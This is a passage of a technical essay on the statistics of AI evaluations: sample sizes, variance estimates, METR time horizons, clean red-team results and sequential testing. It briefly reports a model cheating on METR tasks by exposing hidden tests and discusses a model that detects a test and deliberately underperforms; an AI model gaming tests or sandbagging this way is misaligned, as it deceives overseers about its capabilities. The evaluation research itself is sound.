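Some claims are relative, such as the one in the EU Code of Practice that a new model is no more capable than a reference model. If both models attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract their scores task by task before averaging. This paired analysis removes the part of the between-task variance that the two models share, because a task that is hard for both lowers both scores and cancels out. The squared standard error of the difference becomes

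$$\frac{D+W_A/k_A+W_B/k_B}{T},\qquad D=B_A+B_B-2\,\text{Cov}(p_A,p_B)$$

where $D$ is the variance across tasks of the difference between the models' success rates.

With success rates near 70%, independent samples needed about 4,200 trials per model for a standard error of one point. If both models instead attempt the same tasks, with the two-to-one split and a correlation of 0.8 between their success rates across tasks, then $D$ is 0.056 and 1,960 shared tasks are enough with one attempt per model. With five attempts per model, 840 are enough. Repetition saves more tasks here than it did for a single model because pairing has already removed most of the between-task variance, so most of the remaining variance comes from noise within tasks.

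Pairing helps less with a fixed bank, because $D$ already drops out of the formula. METR (2026) describes the error bars on comparisons between models on its own task suite as only "a bit smaller" than those on single models.

Miller's sample-size formula, which he derives for paired comparisons, follows from the same standard error:

$$T=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,(D+W_A/k_A+W_B/k_B)}{\delta^2}$$

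Here $\delta$ is the smallest difference the evaluator wants to detect. In Miller's example, $\delta$ is three points, there is no within-task noise, and the two models' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100% with a correlation of 0.5. Miller sets $D$ to 1/9 and gets 969 questions, so he suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. But $D$ should be 1/12, because each model's variance is 1/12 and twice the covariance is also 1/12. That reduces the answer to 727. Both numbers are far above the 37 tasks in the running example, mainly because that example has a margin of 20 points instead of three.

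### When the pilot estimate is too low

The formulas need values for $B$ and $W$, which an evaluator can estimate from earlier results or from a small pilot with at least two attempts per task. If a task has an observed success rate of $\hat p_i$ over $k$ attempts, its estimated within-task variance is $\frac{k}{k-1}\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$, and averaging this over the tasks gives $\hat W$. The variance of the observed rates across tasks includes run-to-run noise, so subtracting $\hat W/k$ from it gives $\hat B$.

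Suppose a pilot makes four attempts at each of ten tasks, and the model solves six tasks every time, two tasks half the time and two tasks never. Then $\hat W$ is about 0.07 and $\hat B$ is about 0.16. With only ten tasks, a few different results would change both estimates considerably. If the model had solved every task every time, both estimates would be zero and the formula would imply that no more data were needed.

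The KTH figures show what can happen when a pilot underestimates the standard deviation between sweeps. If the pilot suggests 0.7 points but the true value is 1.5, the evaluator plans 8 sweeps per agent to detect a one-point difference when 36 are necessary. The chance of detecting it falls from 80% to about a quarter. Two equally good agents will appear to differ about 5% of the time if the final analysis re-estimates the standard deviation from the new sweeps, but 36% of the time if it reuses the pilot's 0.7.

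Errors in a pilot's variance estimate can also undermine certification. Suppose a pilot for the running example attributes one third of the variance to differences between tasks, when the true share is two thirds. The evaluator would then plan 15 tasks with ten attempts each, although 26 tasks are necessary. If the evaluator also used the pilot's variance to set the cutoff, a model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would be certified in about 11% of evaluations instead of 5%.

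Ten sweeps give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. An estimate of 1.5 points has a 95% interval from about 1.0 to 2.7, so detecting a one-point difference could take from 17 to 118 sweeps per agent. The evaluator can get a much better estimate by calculating the variance from the task-by-task records instead of the ten totals. If only the totals are available, it is safer to plan for the upper end of a one-sided 80% interval, which after ten sweeps multiplies the sample by about 1.7. A rule-in with one attempt per randomly drawn task avoids the problem because the exact binomial cutoff requires no estimate of either variance.

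### Pooling results across tasks

A statistical model can estimate performance more precisely from the same runs if results on one group of tasks contain information about the others. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents AISI's framework for doing this. The framework is designed partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, because a single task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars.

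Their approach is a compromise between two simpler ones. An evaluator could estimate each group's success rate from its own runs alone, which is noisy, or merge all the runs and ignore the differences between groups. A hierarchical model instead treats the groups as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution at the same time as the individual rates. In its simplest form, with $s_j$ successes in $n_j$ trials on group $j$, the model is

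$$s_j\sim\text{Binomial}(n_j,p_j),\qquad \ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}\sim\text{Normal}(\mu,\sigma)$$

The second part describes the log-odds of success, which can take any value, whereas a success rate must stay between 0 and 100%. The model pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, more strongly when the group has few trials or the groups seem alike (a small $\sigma$). Statisticians call this partial pooling.

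Partial pooling improves estimates on average, but it can hide the group of tasks an evaluator most needs to notice. Suppose a model averages 30% across many groups of hacking tasks, the standard deviation between groups is 14 points, and the model succeeds in seven of ten trials on one group. Partial pooling gives those ten trials roughly half the weight, so the estimate for that group falls from 70% to just under 50%. If the groups' true success rates follow one bell-shaped distribution, this is a sensible correction for luck. If the model has a special skill at that kind of attack, the correction makes a model that is well above the threshold appear to be just below it.

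The prior on $\sigma$ matters for the same reason. In their first test, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that favours values of about 0.1 or less on the log-odds scale, though they describe their priors as mildly informative. With $\sigma$ fixed at 0.1, a group's ten trials near a 70% success rate would get about 2% of the weight and the overall average would get the rest. With $\sigma$ fixed at 1, they would get about two-thirds. Thousands of results can override such a prior, but ten trials on each of two or three groups may be too few.

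In the first test of HiBayES, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The statistical model estimated its success rate at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, with intervals two to five points wide. A simple average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. HiBayES instead placed the overall score midway between the two domains. That is a reasonable target, but an evaluator could get a similar score by averaging the two domain scores. With thousands of results, the test provides little evidence of how the method performs with fewer than 20.

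Another test used GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task. UK AISI's *HiBayES*, an online summary, reports that models solved many of these tasks either always or never. A statistical model that allows for extra variation between tasks fitted these results better than a plain binomial model. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* later compared four methods and found that hierarchical estimates were the most stable on an agent benchmark. The hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. Stability is useful, but an estimate that depends heavily on its prior is stable even if the prior is wrong.

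One decision rule in the HiBayES paper treats two models as equivalent if the narrower of their two intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This can mislead evaluators, because running fewer trials widens the interval and makes equivalence easier to find. For example, seven successes in ten trials give a Bayesian interval from roughly 39% to 89%. If many trials have placed a reference model's success rate between 47% and 53%, its interval fits inside that range, so the two would count as equivalent even if the new model's true rate is 70%. An evaluator who wants to rule out a capability needs a rule that is harder to satisfy with fewer trials, such as requiring the whole interval to lie below the threshold.

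### Five tasks of 16 hours or more

METR's time horizons depend on pooling of another kind. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR pays professionals to complete most of its tasks and times them, then makes six attempts at each task with the model. It fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success on a task of length } t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

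Here $h$ is the horizon and $b$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Certifying a horizon above 16 hours means certifying a success rate above 50% on 16-hour tasks, so tasks near that length matter most.

Only five of the 228 tasks in the Time Horizon 1.1 suite take 16 hours or more, The Decoder reports. If success on them varies as it did for GPT-5 near its own horizon, six attempts at each would estimate the success rate on tasks of this kind with a standard error of 19 percentage points. Unlimited attempts at the same five tasks would lower the error only to 18 points. One attempt at each of 30 different tasks would lower it to 9 points with the same number of runs.

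The curve narrows the estimate by using results from shorter tasks, but the remaining interval is still wide. METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with this suite. Earlier, METR (2026) had expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which made the intervals for recent models significantly tighter.

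How much shorter tasks can contribute depends on how difficulty rises with the time humans take. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost steadily elsewhere. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An evaluator extrapolating to tasks longer than any in the suite has no data to check whether the pattern changes again.

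The human times are also uncertain, and running the model more often does not reduce that uncertainty. METR (2026) estimates that correcting for this noise might lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, but can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The two analyses correct for different problems and move the estimate in opposite directions, so it isn't clear whether the published horizons are too high or too low. The doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation ErnestScribbler tried, but a certificate depends on the horizon itself.

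For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the scoring of the runs mattered more than their number. The model often cheated, for example by packaging code into its submissions that revealed a task's hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
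| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

METR's standard practice is to count runs with cheating as failures. This measures how often the model solves a task within the rules, but it may understate what the model could do if it tried to solve the task without cheating. Leaving those runs out removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. The first estimate falls below a 16-hour threshold, and the other two fall above it. More runs under the same conditions would narrow each interval but would not show which row is right.

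METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model did not meet OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment largely on evidence from outside the trials, namely other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and did not state a rate of false certification.

METR has since added longer tasks, in an update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published in November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the old suite, and others are more open-ended. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. People have to judge the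 results of tasks like this, and an evaluator who relies on one judge can't tell how much of a score reflects the model and how much reflects the judge.

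## Clean results and rare behaviour: an audit of eight test suites

Tests for dangerous behaviour often find none. Evaluators send a model several hundred harmful requests, the model refuses every one, and the evaluators want to conclude that it will rarely or never comply. An event is a trial in which the model does what the evaluators fear, and a clean result is a set of trials without events. The event rates that matter are often far below the running example's 50%, because a deployed model may answer millions of requests, and even a rare event will then happen many times.

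### What zero events can rule out

The calculation mirrors the one for a perfect record. A model with event rate $p$ gives a clean result in $n$ independent trials with probability $(1-p)^n$, so a clean result rules out any rate for which that probability is 5% or less. The highest rate still open is

$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, for small rates, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. It approximates the one-sided exact binomial limit for zero successes, and statisticians call it the rule of three.

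It takes 299 clean trials to rule out a rate of 1%, 2,995 to rule out 0.1%, and 29,956 to rule out 0.01%. Zero events in 520 trials do not rule out rates up to 0.57%, or about one in 174. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 5,700 harmful answers.

These are the smallest samples that can support each claim, and they have low power unless the model is much safer than the threshold. A model with a true rate of 0.5% passes a 299-trial test for a 1% threshold only 22% of the time. To pass 80% of the time, a model needs a true rate of about 0.075% or lower, one thirteenth of the threshold. An evaluator who expects a rate near 0.5% should plan a larger test that allows some events. With about 1,940 trials and up to 12 events allowed, the chance of false certification stays below 5%, and a model with a true rate of 0.5% passes about 82% of the time.

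### How far a clean result should shift belief

A preprint from July 2026 applies this arithmetic to red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses about a model. Under the first, its harm rate is at an elevated level $p_u$. Under the second, the rate is at an acceptable level $p_s=r\,p_u$, where $r$ is usually one half. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For a clean result it is

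$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by $\Lambda_0$ gives the posterior odds. With 520 trials and an elevated rate of 1%, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.07, so a prior probability of 50% that the model is unsafe falls to 7%. With an elevated rate of 0.1%, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%, because at such low rates we would expect few events under either hypothesis.

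To bring the ratio down to a target $\tau$, the evaluator needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\tau}{\ln\left[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\right]}\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{p_u(1-r)}$$

Kaur derives the target from the losses caused by the two mistakes. Let $L$ be the loss from deploying an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay, and let $O_0$ be the prior odds that the model is unsafe. Deployment has the lower expected loss once the posterior odds fall to $1/L$, so the clean result must achieve $\tau=1/(L\,O_0)$. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and the prior odds are even, $\tau$ is 0.01. The last column of the next table gives the resulting sample sizes.

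| Elevated harm rate | Clean trials for 5% false certification | Clean trials when a missed danger costs 100 times a delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 92,097 |

The number of trials needed depends much more on how rare the event is than on how bad it would be to miss it. Treating a missed danger as 1,000 times as bad as a delay, instead of 100 times, raises the first row from 915 trials to 1,372. Making the event ten times rarer multiplies the number of trials by ten. The number also depends on prior beliefs. If the prior odds that the model is unsafe are one to ten, 458 clean trials are enough at a 1% rate.

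Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, but anyone can reproduce these figures from the two formulas above. The choice of hypotheses deserves more scrutiny than the arithmetic. An acceptable model with half the elevated rate would complete 915 trials without an event only 1% of the time, so the sample sizes describe how convincing a clean result would be, not how likely an evaluator is to get one. If an acceptable model never produces the event, 459 clean trials give the same evidence as 915 do under the half-rate assumption.

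The choice also affects one of the preprint's more surprising claims, that when the elevated rate is 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. Both results favour the safer hypothesis here, because a model at 1% would produce about five harmful outputs on average and a model at 0.5% between two and three. When the elevated rate is 0.01%, one harmful output is evidence of danger and provides about 26 times as much evidence as a clean result.

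Rearranging the sample-size formula gives the lowest elevated rate at which a clean result can reach the target within a maximum of $N_{\max}$ trials:

$$p_{\min}\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)}$$

With a maximum of 100,000 trials, a clean result can't halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about one in 72,000, or cut them a hundredfold if it is below about one in 10,900. Kaur concludes that for rarer harms developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. That follows only if the maximum is realistic. Automated evaluators can send 100,000 short prompts, but the limit for long agent tasks is far lower. AISI gave a cost of $85 a run for its simulated network, so 2,995 runs would cost about $255,000. With a maximum of 100 runs, a clean result cannot rule out rates below about 3% at the usual 5% error.

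### The audit

Kaur then applied the formulas to eight published test suites. The audit involved no new model and used only the number of prompts in each suite. The next table shows five of the suites, with percentages from the zero-event formula.

| Suite | Prompts | Highest rate left open by a clean result | Chance of a clean result at a 1% rate | Chance at a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 8.1% | 77.9% |
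| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73.1% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 1.8% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 0.14% | under 0.1% | 12.2% |

Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% rate, but none has the 2,995 needed to rule out 0.1%. AdvBench would have to be 58 times as large to rule out 0.01%.

XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that measure whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. As Kaur also notes, a clean result on either would be weak evidence about how often a model gives harmful answers. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, is therefore the largest suite designed to provoke harmful output among the five in the table.

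The suites do worse at comparing two models. Detecting a drop in harm rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts per model, with a one-sided 5% error rate and 80% power. In Kaur's simulations, power ranged from 15% with XSTest's sample size to 59% with SafetyBench's. A developer with a few hundred prompts may be able to show that a model's harm rate is below 1% but not that the rate has fallen.

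The table assumes that every prompt is an independent trial, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 153 independent ones, and a clean result can't rule out a rate of up to about 2%. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that four of 328 test prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Because Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, this count gives a rate per prompt, with an interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. We can't use it to calculate the rate per response, which determines how often users would see such answers.

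A clean result also applies only to the kind of prompt in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This weakens claims about ordinary use more than claims about attacks, since prompts that are unlike ordinary requests may still be close to what attackers write. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

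### Tests that need only a few trials

A test needs far fewer trials if a dangerous model would nearly always fail it and a safe model would nearly always pass. Suppose a team of skilled attackers gets the harmful behaviour from a dangerous model in 90% of its campaigns and from a safe model in 10%. A campaign would then find nothing 10% of the time with the dangerous model and 90% of the time with the safe one, so finding nothing divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. A passive benchmark at a 0.1% harm rate would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds as much.

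Three failed campaigns cut the odds 729-fold, well past the hundredfold standard. A safe model would pass all three 73% of the time, compared with 1% for the 915-prompt test. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of any real procedure.

A high success rate for the attackers is not enough. If they succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones, five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one did in the first example. An evaluator also can't count each prompt within a campaign as a trial, because attackers choose each prompt based on earlier responses. An independent repetition starts again with a different team or random seed and no information shared between campaigns.

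The evaluator also has to know both rates. The rate for dangerous models can come from a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur reports that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them. The rate for safe models is harder to measure, because someone must first establish that a model is safe.

If a model detects a test and deliberately underperforms, its results will stay clean however many trials the evaluator runs. A positive control that doesn't do the same will make the test look more sensitive than it is.

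### Splitting a task into milestones

For a long task that a model has never completed, evaluators can test the parts separately. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided tasks into ordered milestones and ran the agent ten times from a prepared state at the start of each. The probability of completing the whole task is then the product of the success rates at the milestones.

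In one four-milestone task, two Gemini models failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. A Bayesian calculation with flat priors put the success rate for the whole task below one in 2,700. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalysed the record with confidence limits instead. At 97.5% confidence, the forty failures leave open only milestone rates for which

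$$\prod_{i=1}^{4}(1-p_i)^{10}\ge 0.025$$

Within this limit, the product $p_1p_2p_3p_4$ is largest when all four rates are equal, at about 8.8% each. The success rate for one complete attempt is therefore at most $0.088^4$, or about one in 16,600. Forty failed runs of the entire task would have ruled out only rates above 8.8%.

The gain depends on strong assumptions. Every successful attempt must pass through the chosen milestones in order, the agent must do no better in deployment than it did from the prepared states, and the outcomes at different milestones must have no hidden common cause. Suppose that in 5% of attempts the agent happens on a strategy that works at all four milestones, and otherwise fails at all of them. Its success rate in separate tests would be 5% at each milestone, and multiplying these rates would give an estimated overall success rate of one in 160,000, although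 the agent completes the task one time in 20.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, 2024) found that milestones reduce the variance of an estimate but make it too low for many realistic tasks. An agent may complete the steps in another order, skip one, or reach the goal by a route that the evaluators did not foresee. On seven of ten test tasks, where any run with the right final answer counted as a success, the true success rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% interval. Phuong and colleagues had a fallback for milestones that an agent never passes. At each step the model proposes several actions, and a human expert goes through them from most to least probable and picks the first that seems likely to make progress. The evaluators then convert the ranks of the chosen actions into a probability. This method underestimated success rates even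 more severely, which is the dangerous direction of error when the aim is to rule out a capability.

A limit for one attempt is also of little use for judging an agent that can keep trying. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the same forty failures to calculate how many attempts at single milestones an agent can have if its chance of completing the task must stay below 1%. It can have 185 if every failure sends it back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps the milestones it has passed. In the second case, an agent with an 8.8% success rate at each milestone has a 0.8% chance of getting the four successes it needs within ten attempts and a 1.2% chance within eleven. An evaluator therefore has to know whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt before using a clean record to support a claim about deployment.

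### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A refusal doesn't show how close the model came to complying. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by estimating each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer contains the harmful behaviour. They can sample many answers and count the harmful ones or, when the harmful answer is a specific text, compute its probability directly from the model in a single pass. Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities.

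They convert each elicitation probability $p$ to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$. They then assume that the scores have a Gumbel tail, one of the standard shapes that extreme values take in large samples. Far enough into this tail, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it. If it has slope $a$ (a negative number) and intercept $b$, the score exceeded by one prompt in $n$ is

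$$\psi(n)=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}$$

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore divides $-\ln p$ by the same factor. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 2%. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 6.9 to 3.9. Dividing by the same factor again gives 2.2, so one prompt in 10,000 should elicit the behaviour at least 11% of the time. For one prompt in 100,000, the forecast is about 29%, although the evaluator tested only 1,000 prompts.

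Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of prompt counts and four Claude models, the tail method's average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The tail method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the simpler method in 72%.

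These forecasts are useful, but they can't support a certificate with a 5% error rate. An evaluator who treated the forecast as an upper limit would have been wrong about a third of the time, and the method doesn't yet come with intervals that would allow a safer cutoff. The forecasts also assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts, so they don't cover attackers who adapt to the model's answers. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so a few unusual prompts can change the slope. The method also saves more on prompts than on computation, since in the version that counted sampled answers, the researchers drew 100 to 500 answers for each prompt.

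### Guarantees for every task

Some capability claims cover every task or environment in a family, and an average cannot establish them. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML 2026) analyses when a finite test can establish them.

They first considered an evaluator who wants to estimate a model's average performance in each of $m$ environments, such as different groups of users, to within a margin $\varepsilon$. If the environments share no inputs, results in one contain no information about the others, and the number of trials must grow in proportion to $m/\varepsilon^2$. If they overlap, the evaluator can draw tasks from one mixed distribution $q$ and reweight the results for each environment. A task that is twice as common in an environment as in the mixture counts double there. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the estimates are within the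 margin if the number of trials is of the order

$$\frac{(1+V)\ln(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad V=\inf_q\max_i \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\left(\frac{p_i}{q}-1\right)^2\right]$$

Here $p_i$ is the distribution of tasks in environment $i$, and $V$ measures the mismatch between the best mixture and the environment it fits worst. If each environment is a different half of one shared pool of questions, $V$ is at most 1. With 100 such environments, the shared test needs about one fiftieth as many trials as separate tests, up to constant factors. The result requires no assumptions about how the model works, but the evaluator must know the distribution of tasks in every environment.

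The second half of the paper is about claims of perfect or nearly perfect behaviour, such as that a model adds every pair of numbers correctly or that no prompt will make it reveal a secret. Wu and colleagues prove that black-box testing, in which the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs, cannot certify such claims in general. In their proof, a block of $2M+1$ failing inputs is placed at random among $2^n$ possible inputs. If the number of queries times the size of the block is at most a quarter of all inputs, the evaluator misses the block at least three quarters of the time. The results then match those of a perfect model, so no estimate of the number of failures can be within $M$ of the true number in both cases. Choosing the queries adaptively doesn't help, because every answer before the first hit is the same as a perfect model's. Knowing that the model is simple doesn't help either,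 since a small circuit can contain such a block.

A 40-bit input has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and after a million queries the evaluator still can't reliably distinguish a perfect model from one that fails on 270,000 of those inputs, a failure rate of about one in four million. This is consistent with the rule of three, by which a million random trials without a failure rule out only rates above three in a million. Random testing can certify that failures are rare, but a single failing input may be enough for an attacker who searches for one.

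A small random sample can be enough if the evaluator already knows something about the model. A parity function checks whether a chosen set of input bits contains an odd number of ones, and any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If an evaluator knows that a model computes some parity function, ten random tests have only a one in 1,024 chance of missing a wrong one. Wu and colleagues expect their impossibility result to extend to the neural networks behind language models but have not proved it. No one has identified a comparable property of those networks that would make a hidden failure show up in a small random sample.

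## Stopping a test early: sequential evaluation of language models

The sample sizes so far assume that the evaluator fixes the number of trials in advance and tests the results once. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), an audit of how vision-language models read price charts, reports that evaluators routinely stop paid runs early because the budget is spent, the provider retires the model or the interim results look clear. Stopping early can save many trials if the evaluator uses a sequential test, which checks the results as they arrive under rules fixed in advance. Without such rules, stopping early leads evaluators to certify too many models that don't meet the threshold.

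### Checking after every run

Suppose an evaluator has planned 37 runs for the running example but applies the exact 5% test after each one and certifies the model at the first significant result. Five successes in five runs would be enough, and so would seven in eight or nine in eleven. Each of these tests has an error rate below 5% on its own. But a model at exactly 50% that fails the first test gets another chance at the eighth run, another at the eleventh, and so on. Adding up the probabilities of all the ways to pass for the first time gives these totals:

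| Last run the evaluator is willing to make | False certification |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1% |
| 20 | 9.9% |
| 30 | 12.9% |
| 37 | 14.3% |

The planned test, carried out once after 37 runs, would have falsely certified this model 4.9% of the time. If testers could keep adding runs and stop whenever the results passed the cutoff, that rate would approach 100%, because random fluctuations would eventually carry the results past it.

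A Bayesian posterior distribution means the same thing whenever the evaluator stops, but the error rate of a certificate based on it still depends on the stopping rule. Suppose an evaluator starts from a flat prior and certifies a model as soon as there is a 95% posterior probability that its success rate is above 50%. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would be certified within 37 runs about 21% of the time.

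### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald published a solution in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test. It compares how probable the results are under two success rates. In the running example these are the 50% threshold and the 70% rate that the evaluator wants to detect. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the logarithm of the ratio is

$$\ln\Lambda = s\,\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5}+f\,\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5}\approx 0.336\,s-0.511\,f$$

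Each success adds 0.336 and each failure subtracts 0.511. The evaluator certifies the model when the total reaches an upper boundary and stops without a certificate when it reaches a lower one. With $\alpha$ for the tolerated rate of false certification and $1-\beta$ for the power, Wald's boundaries are

$$\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}=\ln\frac{0.80}{0.05}=2.77 \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}=\ln\frac{0.20}{0.95}=-1.56$$

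The test ends at the upper boundary, and the model gets a certificate, when the results are at least 16 times as probable for a model at 70% as for a model at 50%. This is true of every sequence of results that earns a certificate, so a model at 50% is at most one sixteenth as likely to get one as a model at 70%. If a model at 70% gets a certificate about 80% of the time, a model at 50% gets one at most about 5% of the time, even though the evaluator checks after every run.

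Here is one possible sequence:

| Runs | Results | Total after these runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | two successes | 0.67 |
| 3 | failure | 0.16 |
| 4–6 | three successes | 1.17 |
| 7 | failure | 0.66 |
| 8–11 | four successes | 2.01 |
| 12 | failure | 1.50 |
| 13–16 | four successes | 2.84 |

The model passes after 16 runs, with 13 successes. The evaluator who kept repeating the ordinary test would have certified it after run 11. A model that succeeds every time needs nine runs to pass, compared with five in a test whose length is set beforehand. If the first four runs all fail, the test ends without a certificate.

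To find the average length, divide the average total at the end by the average change per run. For a model at 70%, this gives

$$\frac{0.8\times2.77+0.2\times(-1.56)}{0.7\times0.336-0.3\times0.511}\approx\frac{1.91}{0.082}\approx 23$$

The same calculation gives about 15 runs for a model at 50%. Both figures are slightly too low because the total moves in steps and usually overshoots the boundary. Following every possible sequence of results gives more accurate values:

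| True success rate | Certified | Average length | Tests longer than 37 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.6% | 18 runs | 10% |
| 60% | 37% | 30 runs | 27% |
| 70% | 84% | 26 runs | 19% |

The test is longest on average when the model's true success rate lies between the two design values. At about 60%, successes and failures nearly cancel out, so the total moves up and down by chance until it reaches one of the boundaries. About 11% of tests of a model with a 60% success rate take more than 60 runs.

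Wald's test has no maximum length, so evaluators usually set one. A cap of 37 runs would reduce the power to about 67%. With a cap of 62, the power is still 80% and the false certification rate is about 4.4%, if the evaluator issues no certificate when the runs are used up. The evaluator therefore has to budget for more runs than the fixed design requires, although the average test needs fewer.

A model with a 70% success rate reaches the lower boundary in about 16% of tests, so reaching it does not show that a model's success rate is below 50%. An evaluator who wants to rule out a capability needs a separate test, for example of 50% against 30%.

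Early stopping also biases the observed success rate. In this design, every certificate issued within 35 runs has an observed rate above 70%, because the test stops early only for models that are doing unusually well at the time. The sequence in the table would give an estimate of 81%, whatever the true rate is.

The calculation treats the runs as independent, with the same success rate in each. If the claim covers a family of tasks, the evaluator should draw a new task at random for every run. Running the easy tasks first could lead the evaluator to certify the model before it has attempted any hard ones.

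### Looking a few times

Checking after every run is impractical when runs take days. At GPT-6 Astra's median pace on the Zero Energy range, 26 runs in a row would take about 46 days. If the evaluator runs 37 copies at once, they finish within days, but all 37 have already started when the first result arrives, so stopping early can't reduce the number of runs.

In a group-sequential design, which is common in drug trials, the evaluator does the runs in batches and tests the accumulated results after each batch, using stricter cutoffs than a single test would need. Suppose the evaluator in the running example starts with 20 runs. If at least 16 succeed, the model gets a certificate. If 10 or fewer succeed, the evaluator stops without certifying it. Otherwise the evaluator does 20 more runs and certifies the model if at least 26 of the 40 succeed. This plan has a false certification rate of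 4.1% and 80% power. It takes 34 runs on average for a model with a 70% success rate and 28 for a model with a 50% success rate. It saves fewer runs than Wald's test, but the evaluator can do the runs within each batch in parallel.

The designs differ in how they divide the tolerated error among the looks. The example above requires stronger evidence at the first look than at the second. Pocock's 1977 design uses the same cutoff at every look. For five equally spaced looks and an overall two-sided error rate of 5%, that cutoff is a significance level of about 1.6%.

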